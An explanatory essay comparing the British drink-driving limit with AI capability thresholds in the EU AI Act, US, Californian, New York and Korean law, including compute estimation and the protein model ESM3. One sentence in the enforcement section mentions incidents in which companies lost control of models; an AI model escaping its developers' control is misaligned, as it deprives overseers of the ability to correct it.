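# Writing capability thresholds into law before the measuring instruments exist

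## What a legal threshold needs in order to work

A legal threshold is a level of some quantity at which a duty, a ban or a penalty begins. Speed limits and bridge weight limits cause little trouble because people agreed long ago on how to measure speed and weight. Laws on artificial intelligence have recently added capability thresholds, under which legal duties apply once a system's capabilities exceed a set level, but there is not yet an agreed way to measine what an AI system can do. The leading example is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which places extra duties on providers of models with "high-impact capabilities" and leaves the benchmarks for recognising them to be specified later.

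This problem is older than AI. Governments have limited nickel in jewellery, hormone-disrupting chemicals, exports of fast computers and the size of nuclear tests when the method of measurement was missing, late or not good enough. The British limit on alcohol for drivers has almost everything such a law needs, so this section begins with it to show what the others lack.

### The drink-driving limit in five pieces

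A legal threshold needs five things to work: the quantity that matters, a number, a measuring instrument, a rule for borderline results and a body that decides. The measuring instrument can be any agreed procedure that produces a number or a verdict about the thing being regulated, such as a test, a benchmark, a formula or a reference method. For drink-driving, it is usually a machine.

Police cannot directly measure how dangerous a driver is, so drink-driving law uses the concentration of alcohol in the body as a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for the one that matters. It is a good proxy because the risk of dying in a crash rises with it. The UK transport department's consultation paper, *Proposed changes to penalties for motoring offences* (2026), cites a review of this risk by the health-guidance body NICE. Compared with a sober driver, the risk is at least three times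 as high between 20 and 50 milligrammes of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood, at least six times as high between 50 and 80, and eleven times as high between 80 and 100.

The link can be much looser than that. Police in New Zealand began testing drivers' saliva for drugs nationwide in July 2026. New Zealand Police's *Roadside drug testing operating nationwide* (2026) states that the screening test does not measure impairment. It detects a drug at or above a level that indicates use recent enough that most people may still be impaired. Even with a set threshold and a device to test for it, a driver can fail the test and still be fit to drive.

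Section 11 of the *Road Traffic Act 1988* sets the British drink-drive limit at 35 microgrammes of alcohol in 100 millilitres of breath, 80 milligrammes in the same volume of blood, or 107 milligrammes in the same volume of urine. Before 1967 there was no numerical limit. The prosecution had to prove that drink had made the driver "unfit to drive", as the trade magazine Commercial Motor explained, so each case depended on evidence of that driver's condition at the time. The Road Safety Act 1967 replaced this case-by-case judgement with the 80-milligramme blood limit (Department for Transport, *Life-saving drink drive law turns 50*, 2017).

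A small gap in the specified limits can make an offence impossible to prosecute in some cases. Since 2015 it has been an offence in England and Wales to drive with more than a specified amount of certain drugs in the blood or urine, but ministers have set no limits for urine. *Road Traffic*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, explains that the charge therefore requires a blood sample. If a suspect has a genuine medical reason for not giving blood, prosecutors must use the older offence of driving while unfit instead.

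A government can also change the limit without changing how alcohol is measured. Scotland cut its breath limit to 22 microgrammes from 5 December 2014, through the *Road Traffic Act 1988 (Prescribed Limit) (Scotland) Regulations 2014*. Singapore's home affairs ministry has proposed lowering the country's limit from 35 to 15 microgrammes (Sun, 2026, *Lower alcohol limits, jail for first-time drink-driving offenders proposed*).

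British police stations use breath machines of a type that the Home Office, the interior ministry, has tested and approved. The Home Office's *A Guide to Type Approval Procedures for Evidential Breath Alcohol Analysis Instruments* requires the maker to show, among many other things, that the machine works correctly amid radio interference. Each approval specifies the software version. The Home Office's list of station machines (2023) records that on 5 December 2017 the department revoked a 2005 approval covering three machines and issued a new one the same day.

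At the roadside, by contrast, the instrument was missing for two decades. Police have long carried breath-screening devices, whose results can justify an arrest but cannot support a conviction. Section 154 of the *Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005* provided for officers to take evidential breath specimens, which can support a conviction, away from the station. But *Road traffic devices guidance for police and manufacturers* dates the first procedure for approving a portable evidential machine to June 2013. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety then ran a government-funded competition to get a machine approved by July 2020, offering up to £350,000 at each of three stages. In November 2021, Road Safety GB's *MEBTI available late 2022* reported that portable machines might arrive within about a year, though not for use at the roadside.

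In the summer of 2026, 21 years after the Act, Merseyside Police became the first force to use the technology at the roadside (Salisbury, 2026, *Merseyside Police roll out roadside evidential drink-drive testing*). Until then, officers had to drive suspects to a station for a reading that could be used as evidence. This could take hours, during which the suspect's body went on processing the alcohol. An inspector told Salisbury that the delay could lose the police a prosecution.

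No instrument is exact, so a threshold also needs a rule for readings close to it, or those readings will invite disputes about the instrument's accuracy. In Britain, a drink-driving suspect gives two specimens of breath, and under section 8 of the *Road Traffic Act 1988* only the lower one counts. Following a Home Office circular of 1983, prosecutors in England and Wales also do not prosecute anyone below 40 microgrammes, although the limit is 35. Scotland had the same margin until its limit fell, partly to avoid regular disputes over the accuracy of tests in marginal cases, according to the Law Society of Scotland's *Crown cuts drink drive margin of error as new limits come in*. The drawback is that the working threshold in England and Wales is about a seventh higher than the one Parliament enacted.

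Finally, each question about a threshold needs a body with the authority to settle it. Parliament set the limits and let ministers alter them, the Secretary of State approves the machines, and the courts decide guilt. Disputes stay orderly because the law restricts who can argue what, and where. A driver can bring evidence that a particular machine gave a false reading that night. According to the CPS guidance, a driver who thinks the whole type should not have been approved must apply to the High Court for judicial review and cannot raise the point at an ordinary trial. Without an approving body, each local court would have to decide for itself whether that type of machine can measure alcohol, and two courts could easily disagree.

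### Benchmarks, training compute and standards bodies

For AI, benchmarks are the leading candidate for the measuring instrument, training compute is the usual proxy, and a standards body is often responsible for writing an agreed procedure.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. For example, a tester might run a model on 500 mathematics problems with known answers and report the percentage it gets right. The score also depends on test conditions, such as how many attempts the model gets, how long it may work and whether it may use a search engine, so two honest testers can get different scores for the same model. Benchmarks also become saturated, which means that the best models score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer tells them apart. On 500 problems, the gap between 98% and 99% is five problems, and a few mistakes in the answer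 key could account for it. Breath machines don't have this problem because drivers' alcohol levels don't keep rising from year to year.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. During training, software adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to fit a large body of data. For a typical language model, engineers estimate the total as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to predict each token and roughly four to calculate how to correct the parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data thus needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers choose N and D, so they can estimate the total before training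 starts. FLOP per second is a different quantity, the speed of a chip or computer. Training compute does not directly measure what the model can do.

In standards bodies, committees of experts, many employed by the companies concerned, agree on written specifications, such as how wide a screw thread should be or how a laboratory should test a toy for lead. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) works worldwide, and CEN, CENELEC and ETSI are the European bodies. Their standards are voluntary until a law or a contract gives them force. The limits in New Zealand's drug test, for instance, align with Australian, New Zealand and European standards for such tests. In EU law, a harmonised standard is one that a European standards body writes at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows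 it gets a presumption of conformity. A presumption is a conclusion the law draws automatically, though it can sometimes be rebutted, and here the conclusion is that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

### Legislating without the instrument

A legislature that wants a threshold and has no instrument for it can still act, in four main ways.

A legal threshold can use a proxy. Drink-driving limits use alcohol levels as a proxy for impairment, and several AI laws use training compute as a proxy for capability. This makes it clear from the first day where the duty begins, but how well the threshold works depends on how closely the proxy tracks impairment or capability.

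A legislature can pass the outline of a law now and give someone else the power to fill in the details. Parliament created the drug-driving offence this way, leaving ministers to name the drugs and set a limit for each. They did so in regulations of 2014 and 2015, using figures from an expert panel. The EU usually does this through delegated acts, which are binding measures the Commission uses to supplement or amend non-essential parts of an EU law. Legislators can also leave the technical part to a standards body.

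Another option is conditional commencement, a clause that delays a duty until a stated tool, such as a test method, is available. Evidential breath testing at the roadside ended up in much the same position because there was no machine to do it. A provision can also expire before it is used. The Road Safety Act 2006 provided for courts to have alcohol locks fitted to the cars of convicted drink-drivers, but the locks never came into use because the provision had an expiry date.

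A legislature can also state the goal in words and leave the details to regulators and courts, as Parliament did with "unfit to drive". It can combine this with other approaches, such as a numerical limit. In England, a driver who is under the limit for a drug but visibly impaired by it still faces the "unfit" charge.

### Rules and standards

Legal theorists call a limit such as "80 milligrammes" a rule and a test such as "unfit to drive" a standard. (This sense of "standard" has nothing to do with the documents that standards bodies write.) The usual reference is Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), which distinguishes the two by timing. A rule's content is fixed before people act, while a standard gets its content afterwards, when a court or an official applies it to something that somebody has already done. Kaplow kept this distinction separate from how simple or detailed a law is,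 since either kind can be three words or forty pages long.

The choice is largely about when to pay for information. Suppose working out a rule's content in advance costs C once, and saves s in each later case because drivers, lawyers and judges no longer have to work it out for themselves. Over n cases, the rule is cheaper if n × s is greater than C. The transport department counted 19,709 drug-driving convictions in 2024, so n is large and an expert panel to set limits costs little per case.

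Rules also fit some cases badly. The 80-milligramme limit catches the occasional driver who could have got home safely and misses others who could not. NICE found younger drivers to be at particular risk whatever their blood alcohol, so a limit that is right for other drivers is too lenient for them.

A threshold without an instrument is hard to classify under this scheme. It is worded like a rule, with a level that one can be above or below, but it works as a standard until someone supplies a way to measure. Until then, a company learns which side it is on only when an official or a judge decides.

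### Three risks

People face legal uncertainty when they cannot tell in advance whether a duty applies to them. Before 1967, a driver who had drunk three pints had only the word "unfit" to go by. A breath limit reduces this uncertainty by giving drivers something they could check, although few know their own reading.

Metric lock-in occurs when a measure stays in law after it has stopped tracking what the law is about. A measure can be old without being locked in. England's blood alcohol limit of 80 milligrammes dates from 1967 and the government has been consulting on whether to lower it, but blood alcohol still tracks the risk of a crash, and the argument is over the number. A measure is often hard to replace because other laws use it. Britain's scheme for high-risk offenders, who must satisfy the licensing agency that they are safe before they drive again, starts at two and a half times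 the ordinary limit, so the consultation had to ask about that figure as well.

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging a product, a test or a business so that it falls just outside a legal category without changing what the law is meant to control. A drunk driver attempts it on a small scale by delaying the procedure at the police station in the hope that the reading will fall below the limit, though the delay doesn't change how dangerous the driving was. British law makes it an offence to refuse a specimen without reasonable excuse. It also allows prosecutors to use a back calculation, in which an expert works out the driver's alcohol level while driving from the rate at which the body eliminates alcohol.

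## The EU AI Act's test for the most capable models

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", its category for the most capable models and those of equivalent impact. A provider is usually the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The category has most of the features that make the drink-driving limit work. It is based on capability, it sets a numerical threshold for a proxy, and the European Commission decides disputed cases. However, there is no instrument for measuring capability itself.

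### Article 51, step by step

Article 51 covers only general-purpose AI models, so a provider first has to know whether it has one. Under the Act's definition, such a model displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission decided that it was not feasible to list those tasks. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) instead offer a rule of thumb that a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. A speech-transcription model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train still doesn't qualify if transcription is all it does well. Exceptionally, a model that doesn't meet the rule of thumb is also general-purpose if it can perform a wide range of tasks.

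The European Commission's *Article 51*, an official online text current to 27 July 2026, gives two ways for a general-purpose model to be classified as having systemic risk. Under point (a), a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities when "evaluated on the basis of appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including indicators and benchmarks. The Article doesn't specify which tools to use or what score qualifies. Under point (b), a model qualifies if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientists, that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

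Until somebody chooses the tools, classification depends mostly on paragraph 2, which presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, explains why. It describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations" for capability when the Act came into force, and 10²⁵ as an initial threshold. It also acknowledges that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market, which is too late for a test that providers have to apply beforehand.

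Paragraph 3 provides for the missing tools by requiring the Commission to adopt delegated acts that amend the thresholds and supplement benchmarks and indicators "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The phrase "when necessary" leaves the timing to the Commission, and there is no deadline. The drafting is also a little odd, because it provides for amending thresholds in paragraph 1, which contains no number, and for supplementing benchmarks, although the Act names none.

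### A threshold that moves with the best models

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the ones "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This test is relative, so the threshold rises as the most advanced models become more capable. The European Commission accepts this in its guidelines and does not consider the level to be fixed.

Read literally, "match or exceed" would cover only models that equal the leaders. The Commission instead asks whether a model is "amongst the most advanced models" when the provider notifies it, but does not specify how many models that includes. It is also unclear who must have "recorded" the capabilities, and on which tasks. One model can lead in mathematics and trail in biology, so whether it meets the test may depend on the benchmark used.

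The definition's standard rises as the most advanced models improve, but the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold stays the same until the Commission changes it. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. The presumption would apply to all of them, though it is hard to see how so many could match the most advanced models.

A model that was among the best in 2025 may be mediocre by 2028, but Article 52 lets a provider ask for reassessment only if the Commission designated the model. The article has no such procedure for a model classified through the compute presumption.

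Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) object to the relative test itself in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. They ask why large-scale manipulation or discrimination should count as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models. A smaller model inside critical infrastructure could do more damage than a larger one that few people use. One argument for a moving threshold is that new dangers are likely to appear first in the most capable models. Another is that a fixed threshold would cover more and more ordinary models over time. But a model that can help someone make a weapon in 2026 can still do so after better models come out.

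### Notifying the Commission and contesting the result

Article 52 of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that its model will meet it. The deadline can fall before training starts, because developers allocate computing power in advance. The Commission's guidelines tell providers to estimate the total computing power used for training before the main training run. If the estimate is above the threshold, they report it to two significant figures and explain how they calculated it. If it is below, they must keep tracking the total, because any later training by the same provider counts toward it, even if the provider gives the further-trained version a new name.

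According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider too if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. A company that uses 30% does not become a provider under this test, even if its changes make the model much more dangerous.

When a provider notifies the Commission that its model meets the condition, it can also argue that the model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. Under the guidelines, the provider bears the burden of proof and should include benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is still in training. The Commission also strongly advises adding details such as the model's size and training data. It then considers whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, taking into account how far the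 model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Safety measures are not grounds for exemption because, in the Commission's view, a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce.

The provider has to carry out its duties while the Commission considers the arguments. Before rejecting them, the Commission must send a draft decision and hear the provider. If it accepts them, the duties end, but the provider has to notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

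This procedure requires a way to measure capabilities, which the Act does not provide. A provider can report that its model scored 62% on some benchmark, but there is no official list of benchmarks and no score that marks the level of the most advanced models, so each rebuttal is partly an argument about how to measure capabilities. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has published a proposal for identifying high-impact capabilities (JRC (2025)), but it has no legal force.

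### Duties and fines

All providers of general-purpose models must draw up technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists additional duties for models classified as posing systemic risk, including notification, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity protection. Providers must also evaluate these models. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless their model is in the systemic-risk category. Most of the relevant providers have signed a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply.

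These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can now request information, demand access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce risks, and make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, and the Commission can fine a provider solely for refusing a request for information.

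### Designation, and the hard case of ESM3

Designation under point (b) lets the Commission reach models that the compute line misses. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria that it must take into account. The first three, in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data, and the amount of compute, which the Commission can also infer from the cost, duration or energy use of training. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the other four:

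- the model's types of input and output, "biological sequences" among them, and the state-of-the-art thresholds for each type
- benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end-users.

The Act does not weight the criteria on its list, and the only number in the list concerns a model's reach. In an answer about AI agents, the European Commission states that autonomy or tool use can be decisive, but it does not specify how much of either would be enough.

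The protein model ESM3 shows how difficult a designation could be. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes. A user gives ESM3 part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and it fills in the rest, so users can design new proteins and test thousands of variants by computer. The smallest of its three versions has 1.4 billion parameters and is free to download. The developer, EvolutionaryScale, offers the two larger ones only through an online service with safety filters.

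*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that ESM3 should carry the extra duties because it could help someone design a biological weapon, but concludes that the Act does not meaningfully regulate it at present. The paper puts ESM3's training compute at 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a ninth of the amount that triggers the presumption. Because there are no official benchmarks for point (a), the practical way to apply the duties to ESM3 is designation under Article 51(1)(b).

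Their compute figure is probably for a different version of the model. They attribute it to the 1.4-billion-parameter version, with 771 billion tokens of training data. The formula 6 × N × D gives only about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP for one pass through that data, so this version would have needed about 165 passes to reach their figure. The largest version, with 98 billion parameters, would have needed a little over two. If the figure belongs to the largest version, the smaller version that anybody can download is probably below even the 10²³ FLOP in the Commission's rule of thumb for a general-purpose model.

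Whichever version the Commission chose, it would first have to show that ESM3 is general-purpose, since it cannot designate any other kind of model. ESM3 does not generate human language, and the guidelines list models of physical systems as an example of what normally falls outside the general-purpose category. But ESM3 can generate new protein sequences, predict structures, work backwards from a structure to a sequence and identify what a protein does. Another recital treats a billion parameters and training on a large amount of data as signs of generality. The guidelines allow exceptions for models that miss their rule of thumb, so the Commission could include ESM3 if it showed that a wide range of tasks within one science is enough. The Act does not settle this, and a court might disagree with the Commission.

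The Commission would then need evidence that ESM3's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Qureshi and colleagues supply little. They went through seven steps of a biological attack, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They based these subjective judgements on the model's documentation and acknowledge that no measurements support them. They also cite researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk.

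Better evidence might come from a controlled trial comparing teams with and without ESM3 on harmless versions of the same design problems. The Commission could also compare ESM3 with the leading language models on those problems and collect figures on how many people and businesses use it. Even then, someone would have to decide, without a common scale, how much help with protein design is "equivalent" to being very good at a wide range of other things.

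Qureshi and colleagues consider designation the easiest short-term remedy and would also like the Commission to revise its guidelines. They suggest amending the Act so that a model can be classified as having systemic risk without being general-purpose. That would remove the hardest step but require a full legislative process. In the meantime, people can keep downloading the open version, and restricting access later would not retrieve copies already downloaded.

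### Where things stand in December 2026

The 10²⁵ threshold is still in force. The EU amended the AI Act in May 2026, partly because technical standards for high-risk AI systems were late, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, with updates to October 2026). The official text of the amended Article 51 keeps the same number and still names no benchmarks. There is no public sign that the Commission has since adopted a delegated act on thresholds or benchmarks, or that it has designated any model. Article 52 requires the Commission to ensure publication of a list of models with systemic risk, but the list does not appear to be public yet.

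The Commission has faced pressure to change the threshold. In 2025 the regulatory news service MLex reported that the Commission would inform member states in September of its plan to update it. France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to ease the burden on local companies, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. By April 2026, Bertuzzi found that the Commission had still not committed to a revision. The Commission's web page on these duties describes the threshold as "currently under review".

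The AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for these rules, has begun enforcing them without the missing tools. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, it sent providers its first formal requests for information. The lawyer Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The AI Office therefore has a working idea of which models are in the category, although there is no public list. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July.

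The Commission appointed the scientific panel only in June 2026, ten months after the duties began to apply. Its members can alert the Commission to models it should consider designating, and they advise on enforcement. They have already contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which the companies lost control of models. But on 23 November the panel was still scoping its initial work on evaluations, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It is therefore unlikely to have a set of benchmarks ready soon.

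### What a provider below the compute line can know

A company could easily train a model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP that rivals the leading models. In a 2025 official statement quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Chinese company DeepSeek was cited as proof that a developer can reach the frontier with less compute.

As Article 51(1)(a) is worded, the model belongs to the category as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, and the duties begin at that moment. But according to a footnote in the guidelines, until a delegated act adds other criteria, only the compute threshold and the test for modified models require a provider to notify. The company is below the threshold and has built its own model, so it can expect no fine for not notifying. If the Commission later designates the model under Annex XIII, then under the guidelines the duties start only on the day the company learns of the decision.

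The guidelines are not binding, though, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Court could decide that capability alone is enough to trigger the duties. The practical risk is small, because only the Commission can enforce this part of the Act and it has said it will follow its guidelines.

The company can work out in advance whether it has to notify the Commission, but designation is much harder to predict. It can read the seven criteria and count its business users, but it cannot check its model against a pass mark or a public list of models already in the category. If the Commission designates the model, the company must wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment, and must then give reasons that have arisen since the decision.

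In Kaplow's terms, the compute line is a rule and designation is a standard. Nearly all the scheme's legal certainty comes from the compute line. A company above the line can know its position before it starts training, apart from the outcome of any rebuttal. For a company with a very capable model below the line, the outcome depends on whether the Commission designates the model. The Commission does not appear to have made that decision for any model yet, so there are no earlier cases to learn from.

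### What the Commission can add by delegated act

A delegated act could make the scheme more predictable, but the EU treaties limit what it may contain. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union confines delegated acts to the "non-essential elements" of a law, and the law itself must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power. Only the legislature, made up of the European Parliament and the Council of member-state governments, may decide the essential elements. In *Parliament v Council* (2012), the Court of Justice held that provisions requiring political choices are essential. It annulled rules on sea-border patrols that the Council had adopted under a power to supplement non-essential parts of the EU's border code.

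Under this test, the Commission could probably raise the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, because Article 51(3) expressly covers the thresholds and states the purpose of changing them. It could not use the same power to replace "most advanced" with a fixed level of danger, or to bring in models that are not general-purpose, because both changes would rewrite definitions in Article 3. Only the legislature can make the amendment that Qureshi and colleagues propose.

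Choosing a benchmark and a pass mark is less clear-cut. The Act expressly provides for benchmarks, but its definition is so loose that the pass mark would largely determine which companies have the duties. Hacker and colleagues report a similar concern from another scholar, Palumbo, about how much political discretion the vague idea of systemic risk creates and who receives it. In the Commission's favour, the tools should strongly predict a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk under Recital 111, which gives a court something to check the choice against.

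A benchmark that ranks models by broad ability would therefore be fairly easy to defend. One that tested only for a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, would shift the category from the most advanced models towards the most dangerous ones. A company whose model was included on that basis could argue that this was a political choice for the legislature to make. The Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act, and can extend that by another three, so even an uncontroversial change would normally take a few months to come into force.

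## Training compute as a substitute for measuring capability

Lawmakers outside the EU have also relied on training compute. Since 2023, the US federal government, California, New York and South Korea have all drawn up AI rules that apply above a set number of training operations. Each chose 10²⁶ as its main threshold, ten times the EU's.

### Why legislators chose compute

A law aimed at the most capable models has to identify them early, preferably before they exist. At that stage, developers have no benchmark results or users to count, but they can estimate training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) sets out the case for using this figure. It is easy to calculate, and a company that rents out chips can check it without learning the developer's secrets. It also rises with the cost of training, so a high threshold mostly exempts small companies.

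Scaling laws connect training compute to capability. These are empirical relationships between the compute used to train a model and its loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) uses a version in which loss is proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.15, so doubling the compute cuts the loss by about 10%.

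Legislators care about loss only for what it indicates about a model's capabilities and dangers. Lower loss tends to go with greater capabilities, and greater capabilities can mean greater danger, but both relationships are less regular than the one between compute and loss. Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy" for the risk of large-scale harm.

### Two ways to count the operations

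The formula 6 × N × D estimates training compute from a model's parameter count (N) and the number of tokens it was trained on (D). Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches Meta's published total and is nearly four times the EU threshold.

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case about 37 billion. The amount of arithmetic depends on the parameters in use, so N is 37 billion. With 14.8 trillion tokens of training data, the total is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Using 671 billion in the formula would incorrectly give 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far above the threshold.

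The other method estimates compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they actually reached. In Heim and Koessler's example, one Nvidia A100 chip with a peak of 312 trillion operations per second performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week if it runs at peak speed throughout. At a more realistic 40% of peak, a developer would need about 10,000 of these chips for 13 weeks to reach 10²⁵ operations.

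Meta reported 30.84 million hours of training for Llama on Nvidia's faster H100 chip, whose peak is about 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format. At 40% of peak, this comes to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 16% more than the formula gives. DeepSeek reported 2.66 million hours of pretraining, the main stage of training, on the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. The same assumptions give 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. However, DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in an 8-bit format, which about doubles the chip's peak. At 40% of that higher peak, the estimate would be 7.6 × 10²⁴. All these estimates put Llama above 10²⁵ and DeepSeek-V3 below it, but a factor of two could easily move a model closer to the threshold from one side to the other.

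Heim and Koessler acknowledged that there was no standard method for estimating training compute, but thought the details were not critical because the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold each year. That is reasonable for a regulator who wants to know roughly which models are the largest, but less helpful to a company whose estimates are 9 × 10²⁴ by one method and 1.1 × 10²⁵ by another, on either side of a 10²⁵ threshold.

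A regulator can also use the two methods to check each other. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses this as a way to verify the compute a company declares. Undeclared training runs are a harder problem, for which the study considers protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters.

A compute threshold also has to specify which operations count. After pretraining, developers usually train a model further, on selected examples (fine-tuning) or by rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning). Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and at most about 14% in the large models that they knew of. A year later, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, recommended counting all computation that directly contributes to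 updating the released model's parameters, unless it meets clear criteria for exclusion. By then, developers had begun to release models specialised in reasoning, and most had not disclosed how they divided their compute between the stages.

### The thresholds in American and Korean law

| Text | Compute threshold | Money test | Who may revise it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023, revoked January 2025) | More than 10²⁶; more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Secretary of Commerce, within 90 days and regularly after that |
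| California SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | More than 10²⁶, or a covered model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10²⁵ | Training cost above $100 million, or $10 million for the fine-tuning | Government Operations Agency, from January 2027 |
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | More than 10²⁶, including later training | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties only | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology, first due by 1 January 2027 |
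| New York RAISE Act, as amended (in force from 1 January 2027) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Legislature, with yearly reports from January 2028 that may recommend changes |
| South Korea AI Basic Act and decree (in force since January 2026) | At least 10²⁶, plus conditions on technology and risk | None | Government, by amending the decree, with no fixed date |

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to tell the government about their training plans, the security of their models and the results of safety tests. Its threshold of 10²⁶ operations was meant to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions for reporting. Pistillo and Villalobos found that the Secretary had not done so more than a year after the order was issued, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 without the threshold ever being replaced. The order's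 separate threshold for biology would have covered the protein model ESM3, which exceeded it by a factor of about ten.

According to Pistillo and Villalobos, a May 2024 draft of the California bill SB 1047 included a test of capability. It covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024, as judged by commonly used benchmarks. This test would have accounted for improvements in algorithms, but developers would have needed an agreed set of benchmarks and a reference score. The final version replaced it with the compute and cost figures in the table.

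The cost test would have raised the bill's effective compute threshold as computing became cheaper, without any decision by the agency responsible for updating it. In 2024, training with 10²⁶ operations cost roughly $100 million, so the two conditions nearly coincided. If the price of computing had then halved, a developer could have used 2 × 10²⁶ operations before reaching $100 million.

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he questioned whether the threshold should depend on cost and computation rather than on a system's actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires every developer that trains a model above that threshold to report serious safety incidents and publish basic information about new models. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan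 for managing catastrophic risks.

No California agency can change the compute threshold in SB 53. The Department of Technology can only advise the Legislature, and it must consider, among other things, whether developers can determine their status under the law before training, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute does well on all three criteria, but any capability test would currently do badly on the first. The department must also align its advice with any federal definition, where that is consistent with the law's purposes. Because of these requirements, California will probably keep a compute threshold, even if the number changes.

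New York moved towards California's version. The RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 had a $100 million test for compute cost, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also covered distilled models, meaning models trained on another model's output, if the original model was above the threshold and the new model's compute cost more than $5 million. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has neither provision. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

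South Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies to assess and reduce the risks of systems above a compute threshold, and leaves the number to a presidential decree. The decree sets it at 10²⁶ floating-point operations, but also limits the requirement to systems that use the most advanced technology and pose a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights, which officials have to judge. When the law took effect on 22 January 2026, the science ministry knew of no model that met all the conditions.

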